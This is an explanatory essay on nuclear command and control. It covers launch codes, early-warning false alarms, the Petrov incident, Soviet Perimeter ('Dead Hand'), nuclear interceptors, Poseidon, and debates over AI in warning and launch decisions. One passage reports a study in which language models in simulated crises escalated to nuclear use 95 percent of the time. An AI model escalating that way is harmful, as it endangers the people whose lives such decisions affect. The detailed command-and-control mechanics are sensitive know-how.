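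The active protection system makes an irreversible change to a nuclear weapon without human approval. The military can accept this because the system can only stop a weapon from working. A false alarm also disables only one warhead, whereas a stolen code for a radio destruct command could affect more than one.

### What a code proves

A code that unlocks missiles gives little protection if every launch crew knows it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson 2018, *Q&A*), claimed that for years, until 1977, the code for the unlocking panel in the launch centres was a row of zeros that every crew knew. The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile).

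Blair (2015) replied with evidence from Air Force manuals. The manual in force in 1973 gives zeros as the panel's normal setting. Its launch checklist tells the crew to unlock the missiles with a switch and has no step for entering a code. That step first appears in the March 1978 manual. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes the need to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code".

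The history is the strongest part of Blair's case. If the command had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, then before that the crews could unlock the missiles without receiving anything from outside, whatever the digits were. Anderson mentions that others thought the zeros were only the use control code, but this doesn't explain the 1977 change either. According to Blair, the Air Force's document for Congress pictured the newer panel and did not mention that the older one had worked differently.

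The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and letting one officer sleep during a shift, as many officers already did in violation of the two-person rule. With only one officer awake, the command needed a technical barrier to an unauthorized launch, so it moved the code out of the launch centre.

Even a secret code is evidence only that the sender had it. In Anderson's textbook example, a commander and a subordinate agree that a genuine order is a number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean an attack on Russia, and odd numbers mean an attack on China. An enemy who does not know the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. The number 686 passes the test, because

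686 = 2 × 337 + 12

The check passes whether the commander thought about the order for an hour, sent it at gunpoint or let a computer choose it. An enemy who intercepts the valid order 12 can also add 337 to it and turn an attack on Russia into an attack on China. Orders in real systems are much harder to forge or alter, but better cryptography only makes it more certain that the message came from someone, or something, with the key.

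A president can also lose the card that carries the code without losing the authority to order a launch, and finding the card does not give anyone else that authority. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months as president. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin.

A computer with the right codes could therefore produce an order that opened the coded locks. The crews would find that the codes matched and would have almost no other way to check the order. They would still have to turn their keys, so people would take part in the launch, but no president would have decided to launch.

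The intent signal has the same limit. Designers and crews are required to have a human enter it, but the strong link only checks for the correct pattern. The design ensures that the pattern is not in the warhead and has to come from outside, but not that a person supplies it.

People guard the codes closely, and a computer would have them only if someone handed them over. This protects against accidents, thieves and disloyal officers, the dangers for which engineers designed the locks. It would not stop a government that decided to automate its own launch orders, because that government would already have every code it needed.

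## Automated warning before a launch decision

A president who can order a launch still has to find out whether an attack is under way, and nearly all the evidence comes from machines. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collects and assesses this evidence for the United States and Canada. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, NORAD must warn the leaders of both countries of any attack by aircraft, by missile or from space.

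### From a heat signal to a command centre

Infrared sensors on warning satellites can detect a launch within a minute or two and show roughly where it happened and which way the missile is heading. They lose track of an intercontinental missile when its engines stop, about five minutes after launch.

Ground radars then track the missile. Each echo gives its distance and direction, and successive echoes give its speed. Because a warhead coasts under gravity, a computer can use these measurements to calculate where and when it will land. The radars cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so they usually pick it up some minutes after the satellites do.

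*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how warning data is processed. Computers search the incoming signals for signs of a missile launch. When a signal, such as a strong heat source or a ballistic path, crosses a preset threshold, the system automatically generates an alert. In the United States, two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat before the alert goes to command centres such as the one in the Pentagon, where senior officials check it against other sources.

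The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the sensor feeds. For each missile, software calculates the path, the likely point of impact and the time left, and compares the result with intelligence files to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Other programs track which US forces are ready, display the president's options and compose the launch message after the president has decided. Saltini and her co-authors stress that none of this software makes the launch decision. Much of the system is secret, so they worked from open sources and inferred some details.

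### The minutes available

Launch on warning has a deadline because missiles in silos cannot move. To use them before enemy warheads destroy them, leaders must complete the whole sequence from warning to launch while those warheads are still in flight. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, puts the time for judging an alarm at a few minutes. It assumes that American and Russian forces are ready to launch as soon as they detect missiles in the air. American accounts often give the president less than ten minutes.

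The table shows how half an hour shrinks to that. The flight times are typical and the other figures are illustrative.

| | Missile from a distant silo | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait until radar confirms the satellite report | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Officers assess the attack and set up a call | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
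| Crews receive the order, launch and get the missiles clear | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for the president | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |

The president's share of the time also has to cover getting to a secure telephone and hearing the options. In the first case, acting on the satellite report alone would give the president about ten more minutes, which is a strong temptation not to wait for the second sensor.

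The deadline also depends on whether the president is prepared to lose the silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack, so a president who accepted that loss could wait to see whether anything landed.

### 1960, 1979 and 1980

In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland had been working for only a few days when NORAD's computers indicated a Soviet missile attack. Some accounts put the stated certainty at 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from a missile returns within a few hundredths of a second, while one from the Moon takes far longer:

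2 × 384,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 2.6 s

By the time the echo returned from the Moon, the radar had sent out many more pulses. The equipment matched the late echo to a recent pulse, which made the Moon look like something much closer. The radar worked as its builders intended, but they had not allowed for an echo from so far away. Officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time for a meeting of the United Nations.

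On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and a reserve command post all showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. The attack was a training scenario, designed to look realistic, that had got into the live warning computer. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and learned that none of them had detected a missile. The agreement between the four command posts added no evidence of an attack, because all four were getting their data from the same computer.

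Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, more than two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screens gave different numbers, and NORAD's own showed no attack. The cause was a failing chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other posts. This equipment constantly sent messages to prove that the lines were working. They had the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

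Officers rejected the alarm because the numbers changed erratically and differed from post to post, while the sensors were reporting nothing. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. The two-sensor rule did not protect against false alarms in 1979 or 1980 because the false data entered the system after the sensors.

Auditors found that the problem went beyond one chip. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers in an upgrade that had begun in 1968 and was still unfinished. GAO (1985) traced the false warnings to the chip and to lax test procedures. NORAD had added backup systems by then, but it still used incompatible computers, and its command centre was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply. In 1991 the auditors criticised the next upgrade, which would cost at least $360 million more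 than the Air Force had told Congress.

### What Stanislav Petrov did

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this period as a time of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

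He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached a satellite's sensor and looked like the heat of rocket engines. Soviet designers had chosen the satellites' orbits largely to avoid such reflections. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, against the blackness of space, but that night the Sun, the clouds and the satellite happened to line up.

Petrov doubted the warning for two reasons. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, so five made little sense. He also knew the system's weaknesses. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs, and says the system entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

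Ground radar showed nothing, which many accounts give as a third reason. This could confirm his judgement afterwards, but in the first minutes it was no evidence either way because, as Physics Today points out, radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later.

Petrov's job was to watch the satellite data and report to his superiors. The decision to retaliate belonged to the country's leaders, so the popular story that he saved the world by refusing to start a nuclear war is wrong. Contrary to some retellings, he did report the incident to his superiors, and what mattered was that he told them it was a false alarm.

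Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. That assumes they were ready to launch on warning. The Soviet Union had invested in that ability, but it had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and strike back afterwards. If its leaders had kept to that plan, they would have waited for more than one report from a new satellite system, and the radars would soon have shown no incoming missiles. On this evidence, Petrov removed a serious danger, but it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a war.

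His reasoning was also riskier than its success suggests. An attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the other side's leaders and communications, and an officer who dismissed every warning of a small attack would miss this one.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Both Petrov and the officers who thought of Khrushchev considered how likely an attack was before taking the alarm into account. That likelihood affects the chance that an alarm is real far more than most people expect. The following numbers are invented.

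In a hypothetical warning system, sensors record 10,000 suspicious events a year, such as fires, space launches and reflections. A real attack comes once in a hundred years, so one event in a million is an attack. The system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for only 0.1 percent of harmless events.

In the century it will probably catch the one attack, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, or ten a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

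0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

Harmless events far outnumber attacks, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms. If one event in a million is an attack, a detector that misclassifies one event in a thousand will be wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 alarms.

If an alarm also requires a second sensor that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, the probability that a harmless event causes an alarm is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That leaves about one false alarm in the century, against one real attack, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50 percent. Requiring both sensors lowers the chance of recognizing a real attack only slightly, from 99.9 to 99.8 percent.

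The benefit of a second sensor, like that of a second strong link in a warhead, depends on the two failing independently. Most of the benefit is lost if some causes of false readings in the first sensor always affect the second.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also fool the second | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 1 | 50 percent |
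| 1 percent | 11 | 8 percent |
| 10 percent | 101 | 1 percent |

A satellite and a radar share few natural causes of error. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, can cause a false satellite warning but does not produce a radar echo. However, both systems can depend on the same computer, communication line or software, as the command posts did in 1979.

An attack is more likely during a crisis. If one suspicious event in a thousand were a real attack, an alarm from a single sensor would have an even chance of being correct. Officers are therefore justified in taking alarms more seriously in a crisis, but this also makes them most likely to believe a false alarm when a mistake would be most dangerous.

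Overall accuracy is little help in judging a warning system. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that an AI product from Rhombus Power, a company with US military contracts, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack" every day would have been right every time since 1945. It is more useful to know how often a warning system misses an attack and how often it reports one that is not there.

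### AI in American warning systems

Automation in the warning system today consists mostly of fixed rules and calculations that engineers wrote in advance. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, and it adjusts itself until it can sort new cases, often by rules that nobody wrote down.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave Congress the clearest official account of what the US military wants from AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). His written statement included a section on AI and NC3 for the first time. According to Saltini and colleagues, Cotton called AI "central" to modernizing the network, for processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions, but said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. The US has also committed, in existing policy, to keeping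 a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions, though what counts as "informing" is still open to argument.

The known projects are more modest. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 Defense News reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit planned to develop technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

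Observers disagree about how far advanced AI has been integrated into nuclear warning systems. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is already under way, and cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. These agreements are weak evidence, because the laboratories design warheads and do not run the warning network, and the companies describe the work as research and risk evaluation. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. The public evidence fits Scharre and Depp's view better, but a secret programme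 would leave little public evidence.

### The case for faster sorting

Satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can read in a few minutes. Software that discards obvious false tracks would let them spend those minutes on the doubtful ones. Agahi adds that a program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor's readings resemble those of a broken one. Detecting faults may be the more valuable use, since technical faults caused several of the known false alarms. Some fault detection needs no AI. For example, a simple automatic comparison between the outgoing messages and the sensor data would have exposed the 1980 fault.

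Rhombus officials told Politico that their company had helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan. They said it had spotted activity at Pakistan's bases that others might have misread as a sign of nuclear preparations. Rhombus sells the analysis, so its claim deserves caution.

AI could shorten the three minutes of assessment in the table above, and perhaps part of the five minutes for sending and carrying out the order. The longest item for a distant launch is the wait for radar, which software cannot shorten because radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. AI could save leaders that wait only if it led them to trust the satellites alone.

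### The case against relying on it

Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning program largely on simulations. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns of overfitting, or learning patterns that exist only in the training examples. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the gap between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle. A false-alarm rate measured over quiet years may not hold when both sides are moving launchers and jamming radars.

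Opacity makes such errors harder to catch. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. In 1980 the erratic numbers were a clue that something was wrong, but a trained program may produce a wrong answer that is steady and plausible. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in it can affect both readings, and the two-sensor rule may give little more protection than a single sensor.

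Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to question it. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after their systems had classified friendly aircraft as threats or displayed false targets. People were in the loop, but they had only seconds to decide, and their screens showed the aircraft as threats. A more reliable system could make the bias worse. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because he knew how unfinished they were. An officer whose system had not raised a false alarm in twenty years would not have that reason to doubt it.

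*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with the help of AI, that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act. The case is only suggestive, because the account rests on unnamed sources and concerns a conventional war rather than missile warning, but it shows an error getting past the first readers and into military plans.

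Agahi also uses the American missile strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, but that example is doubtful. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had relied on outdated information and missed changes in satellite images that software might have caught.

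Public debate may also be focusing on the wrong danger. In a widely publicized King's College London study, language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers and policymakers worry so much about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats, and that humans are more likely than AI to start a nuclear war.

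### When the information is correct

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that even accurate information can lead to disaster. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin studies technology and security policy. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. More warnings, images and interpretations then arrive faster than anyone can digest them.

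Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one group's version and 2 million in the other's. Support was 31.6 percent in the first group and 27.6 percent in the second, a drop of only four points for twenty times as many deaths. They call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

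When participants then saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, so they did care about the difference once they could compare. This makes it less likely that the first result came from some people rejecting any nuclear strike and others accepting any strike that saves troops, whatever the numbers. Seeing both options also raised support for using one weapon or the other to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

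The experiment suggests that the list of options affects the choice even when every figure on it is correct. Decision-support software would help draw up the president's list, and adding a much more destructive option could make the others look acceptable even if the software made no errors. However, the experiment involved no AI, incoming missiles or officials, so it cannot predict what a president would do.

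The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to keep warning systems separate from the systems that authorize nuclear use, with a person passing information from one to the other. This would prevent a false alarm from directly triggering a launch order, which matters because Soviet engineers had begun to connect the two kinds of system in the 1980s. It would do less about the problem that worries Slovic and Lin, because the person would still learn of any attack from the warning system.

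## Systems that came closest to automatic launch

The Soviet Union connected attack sensors to launch equipment in a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could give an order. Blair (1993) published an early public description of the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed key details.

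### Perimeter step by step

Published accounts differ on details but mostly follow this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the country's leaders or the General Staff, its highest military body, switch the system on.
2. Sensors measure light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment tests whether it still has contact with the General Staff.
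4. If contact is lost, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew starts the launch of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order.

Blair writes that the General Staff switches the system on by sending part of the missile unlock codes to the bunker. Without that part, the bunker cannot form a valid order, so a sensor fault in peacetime should not lead to a launch. Leaders who sent it would be agreeing to a launch in advance, in case they died before they could order one.

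The sensors detect explosions, whereas warning satellites detect missile launches. Sunlight on clouds, which caused the false alarm of 1983, would not have triggered the explosion sensors. Combining several kinds of sensor also rules out some natural events, such as the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013, which produced a flash, a pressure wave and a tremor but no nuclear radiation. However, the sensors cannot show who caused an explosion, so an accident with one of the country's own warheads might pass this check.

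Accounts of the third step conflict. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that the system waited for between 15 minutes and an hour, then passed authority to the crew if no order to halt arrived. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, writes that the system shut down if that much time passed without further signs of attack and the line to the General Staff still worked. It passed authority to the crew only if the line was dead, and then immediately. If the leaders were alive but undecided, their silence would therefore lead toward a launch only in the first account. Thompson's account is probably more reliable, because he spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system.

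In either version, lost contact is weak evidence that the leaders are dead, because a cut cable or a conventional attack on communications would have the same effect on the equipment. If a nuclear weapon had already exploded on Soviet soil during a war, the test for lost contact would be the only automatic check left.

The last two steps would bypass most of the people who normally take part in a launch. According to Blair, the bunker sends its order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, in silos or on mobile launchers. The rockets record the order and fire themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they transmit it directly to the Soviet missiles, which Blair says launch without any action by their local crews. An American squadron, by contrast, needs two crews to turn their keys before its missiles launch.

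The Soviet Union tested this relay on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test at the time. The test is good evidence that a missile could launch on a relayed order, but much weaker evidence about the sensors, because Blair does not describe how the exercise simulated an explosion or whether the crew had a choice.

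### Did anyone build a fully automatic version?

The main Soviet testimony comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons specialists. The National Security Archive later made it public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The first four witnesses in the table spoke to Hines and colleagues, and the fifth spoke to Thompson.

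| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | The system existed. Once activated in a crisis, it would launch all missiles automatically after sensing light, radiation and pressure. |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | The system was operational by the early 1980s. It was not completely automatic, and someone had to activate it. |
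| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system with sensors, but Marshal Akhromeyev turned it down on Korobushin's advice. |
| Valery Yarynich | Former colonel who worked on Perimeter | The system was real, and people in a bunker received the authority to launch. |

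Horowitz and colleagues point out that the two denials may concern only a fully automatic version. If so, most of the testimony is consistent. Engineers designed a system that would launch without human action, senior officers refused it, and the Soviet Union deployed one that kept a crew in the bunker. The journalist David Hoffman gives much the same account in his book *The Dead Hand*.

Korobushin's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with the other accounts. Surikov says Korobushin advised against the automatic system, yet Korobushin himself described automatic launch. He may have meant the steps after the crew had acted, when the rockets and missiles did launch by themselves. Blair changed his emphasis, from calling the system a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically in 1993 to describing the retaliation as "semi-automatic" by 2007.

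A version with a crew seems the best supported, but the evidence is mostly a few people's memories of secret work. The accounts also don't establish how much the crew could decide. In 1993 Blair described a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds like operating equipment. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's description, in which the officers "could launch" once leaders had given permission, the ground had registered nuclear strikes and all communications had failed. That wording allows for a refusal, but officers cut off underground would know only what their instruments showed, and those instruments would already have registered an attack.

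### Why keep it secret?

A system that guarantees retaliation should deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, but the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

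Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that if the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. Without Perimeter, the leader might feel forced to launch before an attack could destroy the Soviet missiles.

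A serious argument for Perimeter is that, by making it safer to wait, it could have reduced the danger from a false alarm like the one in 1983. But it also moved some of the risk to the hours after activation, when a nuclear accident or a limited strike might coincide with a communications failure. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, which is also when leaders would switch the system on.

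The Soviet Union also used a computer to judge whether war was coming. A KGB program called VRYAN compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to notify leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority. It had no connection to launch equipment. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched the leaders' fears, so the program's assessments reinforced those fears. Soviet leaders, many of them engineers, may have trusted the results more because they were numbers. In 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Soviet leaders allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because they feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

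### Perimeter today

Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Thompson said in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert. Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been chief of staff of those forces in the 1990s, said it had been improved, according to a news report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. Yesin also worried that new American missiles in Europe might make it ineffective.

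Neither officer explained what has changed. Warrior Maven notes that "functioning" could mean anything from a maintained bunker to a system on constant alert. The command rockets, at least, must be different, because Russia has retired the SS-17, the missile named in most descriptions. No public evidence shows whether the crew still has a role.

Russian politicians now use the name Dead Hand as a threat. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

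### The American rocket that carried a message

The United States also had rockets that broadcast launch orders. The Emergency Rocket Communications System was in service from 1963 to 1991, using small Blue Scout rockets at first and Minuteman II missiles from 1968. A one-kilowatt radio transmitter replaced the warhead. If an attack destroyed the normal communication links, officers could record an order in the transmitter and launch the rocket. It would climb to about 1,100 kilometres, high enough for its signal to reach forces within roughly 3,500 kilometres.

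The rocket resembled the last link in Perimeter, but it had no sensors and could not compose an order, so someone with authority had to supply the message. The crews who received its broadcast still had to check the codes and turn their keys. A second system, in use from 1968, could keep transmitting an order after its command centres had been destroyed, but only if a person had already started the transmission.

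American planners prepared for the possible death of the president mainly by giving authority to other people. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, military commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He calls this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry".

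The comparison is fair with respect to the conditions, which are nearly the same as Perimeter's. But an American general could also consider information that no sensor measured, such as a radio report that the president had survived. The arrangement had its own danger, that a commander might launch wrongly or without good reason, and Blair wanted the United States to abolish it.

### Nuclear interceptors run by computers

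Computers played a larger part in choosing targets for nuclear-armed defences than in Perimeter. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which began operating in 1958, was a network of large computers that tracked aircraft approaching North America. One of its weapons was BOMARC, a pilotless interceptor that could carry a nuclear warhead of several kilotons and explode it near a formation of bombers.

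SAGE's computers combined reports from many radars and calculated where a missile could meet each target. Operators judged which aircraft were hostile, and an officer assigned a BOMARC to each target and gave the command to fire. The computer then steered the missile by radio until the missile's own radar could find the target, and a fuze set off the warhead. In a 1958 test, SAGE equipment in Kingston, New York, controlled a BOMARC launched from Cape Canaveral, about 1,000 miles away.

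People therefore authorized the engagement, although the president was not always one of them. In 1956 President Eisenhower approved rules that let air defence commanders use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers without asking him. American and Canadian officers also had to consent to the use of the BOMARCs based in Canada. There was usually time for such decisions, because a bomber flying at 900 km/h takes about 27 minutes to cover 400 kilometres.

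Missile defence leaves far less time. A warhead moving at 7 kilometres per second covers its last 100 kilometres in about 14 seconds. Moscow's current system, the A-135, entered service in the 1990s with nuclear-armed interceptors in silos around the city. A large radar tracks incoming objects, and computers assign and guide the interceptors. According to public descriptions, people put the system into combat mode and the computers then run the engagement. It is not publicly known who has to approve the use of the nuclear warheads, or how far in advance. Safeguard, the American system that operated briefly in North Dakota in the mid-1970s, faced the same shortage of time.

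Such a defence is closer to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon than a ballistic missile is, because the computer selects the targets after activation. A person authorizes a period of automatic defence but cannot judge each shot. Governments may have accepted this because the interceptors explode above the territory they defend and cannot reach an enemy's cities. But a false alarm could set off nuclear explosions over Moscow, which Russian leaders might mistake for the start of an attack.

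### Poseidon

Poseidon, also called Status-6, is an uncrewed Russian torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. President Putin announced it in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, with aircraft carrier groups and coastal areas as its targets. The Pentagon's nuclear policy review that year called it an "autonomous torpedo".

Poseidon navigates autonomously. Satellite signals do not penetrate deep water, so a torpedo crossing an ocean has to work out its own position and steer itself. Ballistic missiles have also done this for decades. A Russian press report cited by Horowitz and colleagues suggests that Poseidon might also use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton doubts this and expects simple, fairly direct route planning, which would be more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its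 own target.

In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had launched a Poseidon from a submarine and run its reactor for some time. If true, this was an important test of the torpedo's propulsion, but it would not show that the torpedo can cross an ocean, evade pursuers or find a harbour. No other government has published data that would settle these questions.

No public evidence suggests that a machine would decide to launch Poseidon. The torpedo is so slow, however, that a war could end before it arrived. Even at 70 knots, its top reported speed, it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York by the most direct route. Russia could not call it back if it cannot receive messages, but a radio link that allowed recall might also give an enemy a way to interfere.

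Poseidon could come closer to automatic launch if it were able to wait at sea for an order to attack. Horowitz and colleagues mention reports of a launcher on the seabed, and they warn that an uncrewed nuclear platform on patrol would depend on its radio link and software, with nobody on board to prevent misuse. Its response to a lost link would then be the important design choice. A torpedo that returned or shut down would leave the decision with people, while one that attacked would resemble Dead Hand on a smaller scale. The United States has been cautious about such platforms. Its new B-21 bomber was designed to fly with or without a crew, but in 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he liked "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions.

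### The case for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which War on the Rocks published in August 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving less time to respond to an attack. A first strike might destroy the command network before the president could decide, and an enemy who expected this would have less reason to fear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, quote their conclusion that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Such a system would detect an attack, select from responses people had chosen beforehand and direct forces to carry them out.

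The concern about time is reasonable. A president with three minutes to judge a warning may have little choice, so keeping a person in the loop might not achieve much. But unlike Perimeter, whose sensors had to register explosions before the crew received authority, the proposed system would apparently have to act on the warning itself to beat the shrinking warning time. It would therefore be exposed to the errors that have caused false alarms.

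Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks, although he favoured AI in most other military work. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think AI can strengthen nuclear stability in several ways, but they wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making", because accountable people should make the moral judgement.

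Another reply is that the United States does not need the system. Submarines at sea should survive a first strike, so the weak point is the command network. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend that countries make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the incentive to automate. This is convincing about the weapons, but a surviving submarine still needs an order. More command aircraft and better radio links could deliver one while leaving the decision to people. They would not help if everyone with authority died, but authority can pass to others, as it did during the Cold War.

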